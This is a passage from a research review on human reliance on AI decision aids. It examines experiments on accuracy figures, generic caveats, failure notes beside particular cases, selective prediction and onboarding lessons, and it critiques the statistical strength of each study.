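By this report's definitions, the predictive values are a very simple condition-specific description. They divide the cases into alarms and silences, and anyone can tell which kind she is facing. The hit rate is also specific to a condition, but to use it the student would have to know whether a threat was present, which is what she was trying to find out. This may be why the group given hit rates scored lower in total than the groups given the overall figure or the predictive values.

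Splitting the overall accuracy figure into two predictive values changed students' behaviour a great deal but barely changed their scores. The predictive-value group led the overall-figure group by 0.4 points with the less reliable detector and by less than 0.1 with the more reliable one, and Du and colleagues report no significant difference. All three groups were about equally accurate at finding threats, but they differed on the tracking task, which students neglected whenever they looked at the photographs.

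Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance, so if the aid's silence is correct 92% of the time, a student should leave it unchecked 92% of the time. That seems wrong for a student who can't tell which silences are mistaken. She should check all of them or none, depending on how harmful a missed threat would be. Schuler's later dissertation from the same laboratory, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), proposes a different standard for the best strategy, which accounts for whether the operator has information about which silences are mistaken.

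Every student in Du and colleagues' experiment read some kind of accuracy figure. Schuler added a group that read none, and found that people with likelihood information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people without it. Operators in his experiments used feedback after each trial to adjust how they responded to alarms and, separately, to silences. A figure is probably more useful where feedback is slow or never comes, as when a doctor does not hear what happened to a patient.

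### A fixed caveat beside every answer

Caveats on chatbots usually contain no figure. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested one such caveat on 400 people. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars. They answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers picked the advice at random from prepared versions, and on the logic questions it was wrong half the time. For a quarter of the participants, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to their problem, because the model might not know the full context.

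The researchers looked only at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, and measured reliance on good and bad advice separately. In the bean estimation task, advice counted as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's first estimate. People could move part of the way towards the advice, so the researchers repeated the analysis with looser and stricter definitions of following it.

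| | Followed good advice: no caveat | With caveat | Followed bad advice: no caveat | With caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 66% | 71% | 56% | 44% |
| Beans, moved towards the advice at all | 91% | 91% | 85% | 78% |
| Beans, moved more than halfway | 80% | 74% | 61% | 53% |
| Beans, moved almost all the way | 47% | 39% | 32% | 21% |

On the logic questions, people who saw the caveat followed less bad advice and, if anything, more good advice, so the caveat does not seem to have reduced justified reliance. With the beans, the pattern is closer to general wariness, because in the two stricter rows people who saw the caveat followed less advice of both kinds. The drop was still larger for bad advice than for good, and only the drop in the bottom right cell is statistically significant.

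The good result on the logic questions needs some caution. Neither change is significant by itself, but the ratio of following good advice to following bad advice rose significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues tested that ratio twelve times, once for each of three interventions on the logic questions and under three definitions for each intervention on the beans, and only this test was significant.

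The caveat did not significantly improve final accuracy on either task. On the logic questions, this was partly because only 36% of first answers were right. A participant who rejected bad advice but kept her own wrong answer avoided overreliance, as the researchers measured it, without getting the question right. The researchers had also asked them not to consult outside sources, so participants could follow the caveat's instruction to verify the advice only by thinking again. In ordinary use, a reminder to verify might help more, because people could look things up, or less, because they have stopped reading it.

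Bo and colleagues also tested two methods tied more closely to the particular answer. One highlighted the words that the model had generated with low probability, and the other withheld the final answer and gave only the reasoning. On the logic questions, people followed significantly less bad advice with either method. They also followed less good advice (52% and 58%, against 66% with neither), but that drop was not significant. Highlighting also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Information about a particular answer is therefore better than a general caveat only if it picks out the errors, and improbable words are a poor guide to where an argument goes wrong.

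### What an overall figure averages away

Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that detects 95% of threats and correctly passes 95% of harmless bags, so its overall accuracy is 95%. Suppose 100 of 10,000 bags contain a threat. The scanner raises an alarm for 95 of those and for 495 of the 9,900 harmless bags. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are real, while 99.95% of the bags it passes are harmless. The 95% figure an officer reads matches neither rate. A scanner that never raised an alarm would have a higher overall accuracy, 99%, while missing every threat.

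People who overlook the one in a hundred are showing *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* examines how this tendency combines with *class imbalance*, a common fault in which some answers are much rarer than others in an AI's training data. The researchers built two aids that diagnosed common cold, influenza or dengue from a list of symptoms. They trained one on equal numbers of patients with each disease, and the other on a set in which 90% of the patients had dengue.

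The unbalanced aid was right on 95.0% of its training cases, and the balanced aid on 82.8%. On separate test cases, the unbalanced aid was right on 73.2% and the balanced aid on 81.9%. A developer who quoted the training figures would therefore have made the worse aid look better. By this report's arithmetic, a program that answered "dengue" for every patient would have scored 90% on the unbalanced training set.

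The researchers then took thirty right answers and thirty wrong ones from each aid, so both aids were 50% accurate on the cases people saw. Forty-six lay people in the United Kingdom diagnosed sixty fictitious patients with each aid, answering first on their own. They did not know how the researchers had trained the two aids. When their first answer was wrong and the aid was right, they switched to the aid's answer 55% of the time with the balanced aid and 12% of the time with the unbalanced one. When their first answer was right and the aid was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced aid and 75% of the time with the unbalanced one. So people used the two aids quite differently, even though the same accuracy figure, 50%, would have described both.

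The researchers think that participants noticed the unbalanced aid's systematic errors and that some stopped relying on it altogether, even where it was right. Another possible explanation is that participants had read that dengue is very rare in Europe, so they had good reason to reject dengue diagnoses, including some that the experiment counted as correct. They still absorbed some of the aid's bias. Seeing the unbalanced aid's advice doubled their odds of choosing dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced aid, and over the sixty patients they came to suspect dengue more often even before they saw the advice.

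Knowing that the aid was right half the time would not have helped with any of this. A note that it diagnoses dengue too often might have let people reject those diagnoses without discarding its other answers, though the researchers did not test one. An accuracy figure has the same problem with the Scheduling Assistant, because one version could miss meeting requests and another could detect requests that were not there, yet both could have the same accuracy. Mohanty reports that Kocielnik and colleagues ran their studies partly to understand how differently users perceive these two kinds of error.

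### The case for general statements

The most obvious advantage of general statements is that they are short. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the caveat spent about as long on the advice as people who did not. Withholding the final answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the bean questions without improving their estimates. Many users look only for enough information to make a decision, so they may benefit more from a one-sentence warning than from a careful page they would skip.

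People get used to a fixed disclaimer, so Bo and colleagues expect it to work best on new or occasional users. Their participants saw it only four times, which is too few to test this. One remedy they suggest is to show the warning only where error rates are particularly high. A developer who could do that would already have most of the information needed to write a condition-specific description.

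A caveat is also hard to make false, but only because it rules nothing out. "Can make mistakes" is true of every aid that is ever wrong, and it stays true when the developer retrains the model or sells it to a different kind of customer. An overall figure can become false more easily because it depends on the cases behind it. The unbalanced diagnostic aid was 95.0% or 73.2% accurate, depending on the cases. Yin and colleagues' four models had stated accuracies from 60% to 95%, but all scored 80% on the dates the workers saw. A later section covers what happens when a stated reliability is wrong.

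The strongest argument for general statements is that they cover failures nobody has found yet. One in eight errors by the bird aid from the start of this report came on an ordinary picture that no description mentioned. An open-ended assistant will meet questions its developer never imagined. For those cases a general warning is the only honest statement available, and it may stop users from assuming that the assistant is safe wherever no fault is listed.

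An overall figure is also enough for users who are less accurate than the aid on every kind of case. This may have been roughly true of most of the speed-dating workers. The feedback screen was a good design for them because it showed the model's score next to their own.

A product can give both an overall accuracy figure and a specific description of where the aid fails, as the bird aid did for some participants, so none of this is a reason to leave out a description when a developer has one. The practical question is how much the description adds for users who already have the overall figure.

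## Failure rates shown beside the cases they concern

The experiment behind the bird example is also the most direct test of what a specific description adds when people already have an overall figure. Cabrera and colleagues ran it with 225 crowdworkers from the United States, each of whom did only one of three tasks, including the one with birds.

### Three tasks, three groups

In one of the other two tasks, people judged whether a Chicago hotel review came from a real guest or from somebody paid to invent it. In the other, they chose one of ten labels for a satellite photograph, such as glacier or golf course. The researchers wanted tasks that differed in how well people do without help. Working alone, people were right about 56% of the time on the reviews, little better than guessing, and about 90% of the time on the satellite images.

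Each task had three groups of 25 people. The no-aid group worked alone. The aid-only group saw the aid's answer to every case and read beforehand that the aid was 90% accurate. The notes group had the same aid and read the same figure, but ten of the thirty cases also had a short note beside them giving the aid's record on cases of that kind. Comparing the aid-only and notes groups therefore tests the effect of adding condition-specific descriptions to a global limitation statement. No group saw the descriptions without the overall figure.

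The aid's scripted errors followed the same pattern in the other two tasks as in the birds, but in different subgroups.

| Task | Subgroup where the aid was 40% accurate | Subgroup where it was 20% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Under 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

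The researchers took the review subgroups from work on common failures of language models and the satellite subgroups from classes that real classifiers had confused. For the birds, they picked pairs of closely related species. The notes on reviews read roughly "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". For satellite images and birds, which each had ten possible answers, the notes were closer to "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time".

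Workers earned $2 for about fifteen minutes, with no bonus for right answers. The researchers thought that wanting the work approved was incentive enough, because people without the aid did no worse on the reviews than people in an earlier study that paid a bonus. They dropped 13 people who failed an attention check and three who scored below 10%. That should leave 209 people, though the published test statistics imply 205. With either total, each group had about 23 people.

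### Where the notes made a difference

The table lists every difference between groups that was statistically significant after correction for comparing three groups at once.

| Cases | Reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Notes beat no aid | None | Notes beat no aid |
| 20 ordinary cases | Notes and aid-only both beat no aid | Notes and aid-only both beat no aid | Notes and aid-only both beat no aid |
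| 5 cases, aid 40% accurate | None | None | None |
| 5 cases, aid 20% accurate | None | None | Notes and no aid both beat aid-only |

Over all thirty cases, the notes group beat the no-aid group by about 14 points on reviews and 8 points on birds (the midpoints of the reported confidence intervals, 6 to 22 and 0 to 16). The aid-only group did not significantly beat the no-aid group in any task. However, the notes and aid-only groups did not differ significantly from each other in any of the three tasks over all thirty cases, so these results don't show that the notes made the difference. If one group scores eight points above the baseline and another scores six, the first difference may be significant when the second is not, even though the two groups are only two points apart.

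The experiment was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The width of those intervals implies that two groups had to differ by about eight points overall for the difference to be significant. That is close to the ten points that the 60% user could gain on the birds by using the notes perfectly. Only five of the thirty pictures were woodpeckers, so even a 40-point gain on woodpeckers would have raised the overall score by less than seven points. The results therefore leave open whether adding specific descriptions beats giving the overall figure alone.

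The woodpecker pictures are the best evidence in favour of the notes. The test across the three groups gave p = 0.002, which would survive a correction for all nine subgroup tests. People who saw only the aid's answers did worse on these pictures than people with no aid. The researchers attribute this to people trusting the aid when it named the wrong woodpecker, even though they could tell the two apart. People who saw the notes made this mistake less often. The notes undid the harm from the aid, and on the ordinary pictures the notes group still benefited from the aid's good answers. The notes group's average was higher than both the no-aid group's and the aid's own 73.3%, the only case of complementarity in the experiment.

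On the reviews, the notes had no detectable effect on the cases they accompanied. The researchers think people who knew the aid was probably wrong still did not know whether to override it. Yet anyone who reversed the aid's answers in the 20% subgroup and accepted the rest would have scored 83.3%. The notes group scored about 70%, less than if they had accepted every answer. Perhaps they did not think of reversing the answers, or were reluctant to contradict the aid on the basis of a percentage alone. A note that recommended the opposite answer might have worked better.

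On the satellite images, people were good enough to find and fix the aid's errors without notes. They had little to gain from an aid so much less accurate than they were.

The notes group significantly outscored the aid-only group in only one subgroup of one of the experiment's three domains. A recent summary by Blanchard and colleagues overstates this result, reporting that descriptions of where an aid tends to fail improved error verification and appropriate reliance across three domains. The experiment measured whether final answers were right, not verification, which Blanchard and colleagues define as checking an answer against another source.

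### Cases without a note

Cabrera and colleagues expected the notes to help on the cases that carried them. They report that, to their surprise, people who saw notes on some cases relied more on the aid for the cases without notes, and they call this second effect the more consistent of the two. Their explanation is that an aid whose errors fall into a few predictable subgroups seems more dependable everywhere else.

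The significance tests do not establish this idea, though it is plausible. The extra reliance would have been justified, because the aid was right on 95% of the cases without notes. On the twenty ordinary cases, the notes group and the aid-only group both did better than the no-aid group in every task. The researchers report no significant difference between the notes and aid-only groups on the ordinary birds. On the ordinary reviews and satellite images, they report significant differences only with the no-aid group.

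The reported intervals allow a rough estimate of the difference between the notes group and the aid-only group. On the ordinary reviews, the aid-only group beat the no-aid group by about 13.5 points and the notes group beat the no-aid group by about 20.5. The notes group was therefore about seven points ahead of the aid-only group, or roughly one and a half reviews out of twenty, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. On the satellite images, the same calculation gives a difference of one point. So the evidence for extra reliance comes mostly from one task, and even there the difference could be due to chance.

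If the effect is real, a small increase in justified reliance on cases without a note could matter more than a large improvement on a rare subgroup, because most cases a user meets will have no note. The effect would also mean that users treat the absence of a note as reassurance, which is dangerous when the aid has faults that nobody has described.

### Trust ratings and learning

After the thirty cases, the researchers asked the aid-only and notes groups how helpful the aid was, how likely they were to use it again and how much they trusted it. They had predicted that notes would raise all three ratings, but ratings were overwhelmingly favourable in both groups and did not differ significantly in any task. Ratings again did not track behaviour, as the two groups performed differently with the same aid in the woodpecker task but rated it similarly.

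The researchers also fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy over the thirty cases. In the notes group, accuracy rose significantly on reviews, by 0.62 points per case (about 18 points from start to finish), and on birds, by 0.31 points per case (about nine points). The researchers conclude that notes help people learn to work with an aid more quickly.

That conclusion is stronger than the curves justify. A significant rise in one group but not in another does not show that the first group learned faster. On the birds, the researchers say the notes group did better than the aid-only group throughout and improved at a similar rate. The two groups started level and then moved apart only on the reviews. (Elsewhere the researchers say that accuracy on the reviews converges over time, which seems to be a slip.) On the satellite images, the notes group started well ahead of the no-aid group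 and finished about level with it. The researchers analysed the curves after seeing the data and present the results as ideas for further study.

The bird results suggest that people with notes knew about the failures from the first picture, while people without notes needed time to notice them. That early advantage is still useful if people use the aid only briefly.

### What the design did for the participants

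The software put the notes on exactly the ten cases they concerned. Nobody had to decide whether a description applied to a case, so the experiment did not test the third premise, that the user recognises the case. The researchers' example of a review note does not name the feature that causes the trouble. A reader told that the aid is 20% accurate on "this type of instance" has to guess whether the trouble is the length, the exclamation marks or something else. People could use such a note without learning the conditions in which the aid fails.

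A product could place the review notes the same way, because a program can count words and exclamation marks. Notes about birds are harder to place because the true species is unknown when the software is identifying a bird. The software could attach the woodpecker note whenever the aid proposes one of the two woodpeckers, but it would then miss any picture of them that the aid labels as another bird. The researchers avoided this problem because they knew what every picture showed. Their placement may also have given away part of the answer, since a note that appears only on pictures of the two woodpeckers cuts the possible answers from ten to two.

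Another problem is that participants were told the aid was 90% accurate, but it was right in only 73.3% of the cases they saw. Cabrera and colleagues argue that this should not affect the comparison, because both groups with an aid read the same figure. But only the notes group also read something that corrected it, so any advantage they had could come partly from that correction. An aid-only group that read "73% accurate" would have been a fairer comparison.

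The mismatch also made the notes look more useful than they would be for an aid that really was 90% accurate. If such an aid were right on 95% of ordinary cases and on 40% and 20% of the cases in two equally common subgroups, those subgroups would make up only about 8% of all cases, compared with a third in the experiment. A user who corrected every error in the cases with notes would gain 5.4 percentage points of accuracy with that aid, compared with 23.3 in the experiment.

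The experiment lacked two groups that would have made its results much easier to interpret. One would have seen only "check this one" beside the same ten cases, which would have separated the effect of the failure rate from the effect of drawing attention to the right cases. The other would have seen notes that were wrong or left out a subgroup. Without that group, the experiment tests the most favorable conditions, in which every note is true and only one error in eight occurs in a case without a note.

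Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their participants were not experts, and a doctor or lawyer might notice the failures unprompted or pay less attention to the notes. People may also be more cautious when mistakes have consequences, as they do for a radiologist classifying tumours.

### Three principles for writing a description

The researchers wrote the notes according to three principles:

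- A description should be *actionable*, suggesting whether to override the aid and what to answer instead.
- It should be *simple*, meaning short and easy to remember.
- It should be *significant*, which limits descriptions to behaviour that is common or has serious consequences.

Bansal and colleagues found that people work best with an aid whose errors are easy to define, which is one argument for simplicity. The argument for significance is that people learn to ignore constant alerts.

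The experiment did not vary any of these properties, so it can't show which of them matter. Its results fit the first principle best. The only notes that clearly helped were about two woodpeckers that the aid confused. These notes gave people the likely alternative as well as a reason for doubt. A bare accuracy rate on the reviews did not help. However, the notes on wrens, clouds and golf courses also named a confusion and had no detectable effect.

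The principles can also conflict. A note that names the likely alternative is longer than one that gives a rate. Showing notes on a third of all cases is also hard to reconcile with reserving them for what is significant. A fifteen-minute session is too short to show whether people would have begun to ignore the notes.

### Pointing out what is odd about a case

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), whom Cabrera and colleagues cite for simplicity, tested a different kind of notice, which names a feature of the case but gives no failure rate. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, they asked people to estimate the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a simple model. The model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, at about $350,000 a bathroom and $1,000 a square foot. This worked reasonably well for ordinary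 apartments, but for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its price far too high.

In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula were worse at correcting these prices than people who saw only the result. This surprised the researchers, since seeing how a price was calculated might help people notice when it makes no sense. They suspected that the extra numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd layout. In a third experiment, people first estimated every price on their own, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting errors.

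The fourth experiment tested the explanation directly. The researchers recruited 800 people and varied whether they saw the formula and whether they saw a notice. The notice, shown in red above two apartments, said that their combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked people to take this into account. Both apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. One was 726 square feet and the other was 350. An ordinary apartment shown between them had no notice.

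People who saw the notice moved further from the model's inflated price on both apartments (p < 0.001 for each). Without the notice, people again stayed closer to the inflated price if they could see the formula, but with the notice this difference was not significant.

This is stronger evidence than the bird experiment that a notice beside the right case can change what people do. The groups were about nine times as large, and the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. Unlike the example review note, the notice also told people which feature to think about. It did not say that the model was wrong or in which direction, but pointing out the oddity was enough because most people know enough about homes to see that three bathrooms in 350 square feet are not worth what the model estimates. This kind of notice would help someone less if she couldn't tell two wrens apart.

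The experiment compared the notice with no notice at all, so it does not show that this notice works better than a general caveat. Like the bird experiment, it is also weak because notices appeared only on cases where the model was badly wrong. Someone who moved away from the model's price at every notice would have done well, and nobody saw a notice on an unusual apartment that the model had priced correctly. The researchers also invented both apartments, so there was no true price, and success meant moving away from a figure they judged unreasonable.

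Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases so that an aid can alert its users. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) tested such detectors on images, audio and motion data from health applications. The detectors estimate whether a new input differs from the model's training data, and users see the result as a confidence score. In an online study, people found predictions with low scores less trustworthy and were less willing to base medical decisions on them. This caution is appropriate if the detector is right, but the result doesn't show that anyone made better decisions.

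### Notes on a real aid

Few researchers have repeated the test of notes with failure rates. Blanchard and colleagues tabulated 18 studies of how people check AI advice, and only the one by Cabrera and colleagues showed users how accurate the aid was for the kind of case in front of them. The closest later test comes from separate research on teaching people when to use an aid.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used real models instead of a script and had a program instead of a researcher find the subgroups. The program looked for clusters of similar cases in which people would do better to change how they used the aid, and a language model described each cluster. When a new case fell into a cluster, the screen showed the description and a recommendation either to use the aid's answer or to ignore it.

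People in one task decided whether each of 20 blurred road photographs contained a traffic light. People in the other answered 15 multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. Each group had about 50 people.

| | Person alone | Aid alone | Person with aid | Person with aid and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights: right answers | 78.5% | 79.0% | 77.2% | 81.4% |
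| Traffic lights: seconds per case | 5.4 | n/a | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| Exam questions: right answers | 52.8% | 72.9% | 75.0% | 69.8% |
| Exam questions: seconds per case | 30.6 | n/a | 23.6 | 29.5 |

With the notes, performance was about four points higher on the traffic lights and about five points lower on the exam questions. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.206 and p = 0.101). The researchers call the drop on the exam questions "weakly significant", which overstates the evidence, but they also conclude that showing such recommendations in this form is not an effective strategy.

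In a simulation, users who followed the program's rules were wrong on 17.8% of the traffic-light photographs, only about three points better than the aid alone. People and the aid were each about 79% accurate on average. The program searched for cases where their accuracy differed and found some, but the gain from them was small.

On the exam questions, people were 20 points less accurate than the aid, so advice to ignore it could help them only on questions where it was unusually bad. With notes, they pressed the button to accept the aid's answer on 34% of the questions, compared with 40% without notes, and they spent six seconds longer on each question. Mozannar and colleagues add that GPT-3.5's explanations often included a statement that it could not answer, so people already had a warning about some of its errors.

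The experiment also doesn't compare specific descriptions with general statements, because everyone who worked with the aid, including the people without notes, had first read a card giving its overall accuracy and its accuracy on several subgroups. The notes added advice, divided the cases more finely and put the information beside the cases. The traffic-light card gave the aid's accuracy as 90% on photographs with more than five traffic lights, 62% on those with one to four and 86% on those with none. A person trying to decide whether a photograph contains a traffic light can't use these figures, because they depend on the answer.

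Some participants were also trained on the same clusters before they started, as the next section describes. Those who then saw the notes on the traffic-light photographs used the button to accept the aid's answer 66.5% of the time, compared with 25.5% for those who had only the training. Their accuracy was slightly lower, at 79.9% against 82.6%. So notes beside the case can greatly change how often people accept the aid's answer without making their own answers more accurate.

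### The user's own record, and withheld answers

A user needs to know how good she is at a kind of case, as well as how often the aid fails on it. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) used a model of each person's decisions to estimate how likely she was to be right on the case in front of her, and showed that estimate with the aid's own likelihood of being right. The researchers also tried changing the order of work, or the recommendation, to suit the two estimates. Mozannar and colleagues report that displaying both likelihoods improved performance on a task of predicting people's incomes.

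This approach depends on how well the software can model the user. The researchers acknowledge this, and found that their method was only slightly better than the aid's confidence alone at identifying cases where the person or the aid could make up for the other's mistakes. They suspect that people and the aid did not complement each other enough for any method to do much better. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes earlier findings on whether the aid's confidence alone changes reliance as mixed.

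Developers can also use *selective prediction*, in which the system withholds its answer on cases where that answer is likely to do harm and leaves the person to decide alone. This would have suited the woodpeckers, which people named more accurately without the aid. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested the method on data from conservation work, varying whether people saw the prediction on these cases and whether they were told that the system had deferred to them. People became significantly more accurate when they were told of the deferral but not shown the prediction.

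Withholding an answer also discards whatever was useful in it, and people may draw conclusions from its absence. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians on a task where several labels could apply to one patient. Withholding predictions partly offset the harm that inaccurate ones did to treatment decisions. But clinicians who learned that the AI had abstained made significantly more false negative errors, failing to mark labels that applied. Some may have taken the missing answer to mean that nothing was wrong.

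## Recognising a described case and answering it better

When a manual or training session describes an aid's failures in advance, users have to recognise the cases themselves. Researchers began testing such briefings in air traffic control at least two decades ago.

### Briefing operators on a tool's weak spots

Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, had air traffic controllers look for aircraft on course to conflict with each other in a real-time simulation. They used an automated tool that was very reliable in normal traffic but less reliable in "Free Flight" scenarios, in which some aircraft departed from their flight plans. Only one of the two groups had a short training session that warned them about this difference.

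The warned controllers trusted the tool less in Free Flight, as Masalonis had predicted, but they did not perform better overall. They reported more conflicts, including some that did not exist. This is a *bias shift*, in which a controller needs less evidence to raise an alarm, so she misses fewer real conflicts and raises more false alarms without getting better at distinguishing real conflicts from false ones. A bias shift can be worth having where a missed conflict could cause a collision. But a general warning might have produced one too, so the result is weak evidence for naming the condition.

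The warned controllers also said they were generally more likely to accept the tool's judgements without question. This was usually the best choice, because the tool was usually right. Cabrera and colleagues similarly reported that people who saw notes on some pictures relied more on the aid for the rest.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, found a clearer gain. They studied automation that is highly reliable and whose reliability never varies, conditions in which people often miss failures. Participants who learned how its reliability depended on context detected significantly more failures. The researchers think these participants understood the automation better and so divided their attention more efficiently. However, they compared their results with those of earlier experiments, whose participants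 may have differed in other ways. The earlier participants had also received no information about reliability, so a general warning might have helped them too.

Masalonis later returned to the question in *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017), which tested 16 volunteers with no experience of traffic flow tools at the US Federal Aviation Administration's technical center. In each of ten scenarios, they had four minutes to move five flights off a route closed by severe weather. Six other routes were open, each with a score based on its weather, congestion and delay. To see those figures, participants had to select a route and wait three seconds, so checking every route for every flight could take ninety seconds of waiting alone. Meanwhile, they had to report crowded sectors of airspace and sort incoming messages, with four of each task in quiet scenarios and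 ten in busy ones.

In eight of the scenarios, a tool recommended either one route or three for each flight. When the tool was reliable and recommended one route, it chose the best route for four of the five flights and the second best for the other. When it was unreliable, it chose the second or third best every time. The version called Algorithm X was reliable for eastbound flights and unreliable for westbound ones, and the version called Algorithm Y was the reverse.

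All 16 participants learned in training that the quality of the recommendations would vary from scenario to scenario, which is a global limitation statement. Half also saw three slides explaining the pattern and received a printed card as a reminder. The experiment therefore comes close to testing the claim directly. Everyone saw the algorithm's name and the direction of flight before each scenario, so the briefed participants could recognise the condition without effort. The others learned after each scenario how good the recommendations had been, but the researchers had deliberately made the pattern hard to deduce.

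The briefed participants did not score significantly higher overall (p = 0.089). The two groups scored about the same in quiet scenarios, but the briefed group did better in busy ones (p = 0.010). The researchers suggest that participants with time to spare could check routes for themselves, however good the recommendation was. Those short of time could not check everything, and only the briefed group knew when they could safely skip a check.

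The groups' ratings of the tool fit this explanation.

| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | Briefed | Not briefed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's performance in reliable scenarios | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Tool's performance in unreliable scenarios | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Tool's performance over the whole experiment | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| Likelihood of using its suggestions | 6.6 | 4.8 |

The briefed group also said they relied on the tool more when it was reliable, while the other group reported relying on it about equally in both conditions.

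This result needs repeating because each group had only eight people. The analysis tested fifteen effects on the route scores, and the interaction between briefing and workload (p = 0.003) would barely remain significant after correcting for that many tests. The benefit was also small. The chart of these scores runs from 4,000 to 4,300 points, so the briefed group's lead in busy scenarios was less than 8%. The slides explained which airline and which controllers had advised on each algorithm, so the experiment can't separate the effect of naming the condition from the effect of giving a reason. The researchers add that experienced traffic managers might ignore recommendations that conflict with strategies that have worked for them.

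Woroch and colleagues told the briefed group when the tool was more or less reliable but gave no percentages, because they were worried by a 2002 laboratory study by Wiegmann in which some participants agreed with an aid about as often as its stated reliability. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time on questions with two answers, and a user accepts a random 80% of its answers and reverses the rest. She can expect to be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, compared with 80% if she accepted every answer.

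A condition-specific figure could invite the same mistake. A birdwatcher who reads that the aid is "40% accurate" on wrens might accept two of its wren answers in every five. If she is right about wrens 60% of the time on her own, she would then be right 52% of the time, compared with 40% if she accepted all the aid's answers and 60% if she ignored them. Telling her to name the wrens herself would help her more than giving her the figure.

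### Lessons with examples

Most failure conditions are not labelled on the screen. Mozannar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which they asked participants to describe where an aid did much better or worse than people. The aid was simulated, so they could check the answers, and only half of the participants described the conditions accurately. Those who did then performed significantly better. This doesn't show that the knowledge helped them, because people who are good at spotting such patterns may be good at the task anyway.

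In their 2023 experiments, the researchers gave people the descriptions in a set of lessons instead of asking them to work the descriptions out. The previous section covered the participants who saw notes beside the traffic-light photographs and exam questions. Other participants took lessons before they started. These lessons were based on the same clusters of cases, which a program had found. In each lesson, the participant answered one example with the aid's help and learned whether she and the aid had been right. She then read a description of the group the example came from, advice to use or ignore the aid there, and how accurate the aid and people were on that group. She could also browse other examples from it. At the end she repeated the lessons she had got wrong.

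The table gives the traffic light results. One group took shorter lessons, which used clusters from a different program and ended after the feedback on each example, so they included no descriptions.

| | No lessons | Full lessons | Lessons without descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 77.2% | 82.6% | 80.4% |
| Pressed the button to use the aid's answer | 16.5% | 25.5% | 24.4% |
| Seconds per photograph | 7.8 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

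The full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons), though the paper elsewhere gives the gain as 5.2. People who took them were also faster. Their accuracy of 82.6% was higher than the 79.0% of the aid alone and the 78.5% of people alone. That would be complementarity, but the researchers tested the lessons only against the group without them. Based on the published standard errors, the lead over people alone was just under two standard errors.

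It is harder to credit the descriptions with the gain. Mozannar and colleagues argue that the lessons without descriptions did not raise accuracy significantly, so the benefit must have come from more than familiarity with the task. But the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the difference could easily be chance.

The descriptions were also too vague to help much. One covered "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car. Another covered outdoor scenes by day or night with several cars, traffic lights and signs. Users would struggle to tell which of these descriptions applied to a blurred photograph.

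People may have learned something simpler from the lessons, namely to use the aid when they can't see clearly. The researchers asked participants how they had decided when to use the aid, and had a language model summarise the replies. Those who had taken the full lessons tended to describe using it when they were uncertain, particularly when visibility was poor or objects were too far away. People without lessons tended to describe relying on their own judgement first. The button data partly support this, but the instructions asked people to press the button only if the aid had helped them, so the percentages do not show how often people agreed with it. The rule is useful, but people could learn it from a few examples with feedback.

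The exam questions showed the opposite pattern. Most of the descriptions were clear, such as those of questions on psychology and neuroscience, or of mathematical questions involving calculation. Yet people who took the lessons got 74.4% right, compared with 75.0% for people who did not (p = 0.792). Those who took the lessons did spend about three seconds less on each question.

Even people who took no lessons had read a card with the aid's accuracy on several subjects, and there was little left to gain. The card listed three subjects on which the aid was right less than half the time: global facts (42%), machine learning (43%) and moral scenarios (44%). A user who was right 50% of the time on every subject, the average the card gave for people, would gain 8, 7 and 6 points on these subjects by answering them herself instead of accepting the aid's answers. The researchers drew equal numbers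 of questions from fourteen subjects, so if she accepted the aid's answers on the other eleven, her score on the whole test would rise by 21 ÷ 14, or 1.5 points. The standard error of each group's average was about 1.7 points, so an experiment of this size could not have detected the gain even if everyone had followed the card perfectly.

### Predicting when the aid will fail

A test score can therefore stay flat even if people learn exactly what the lessons teach. For this reason, Stringham and colleagues returned to the exam questions and measured anticipation accuracy. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions, would not use it, or were uncertain. Participants did not have to answer the questions. They then learned the descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues had generated, practised with feedback, and judged the same 20 questions again.

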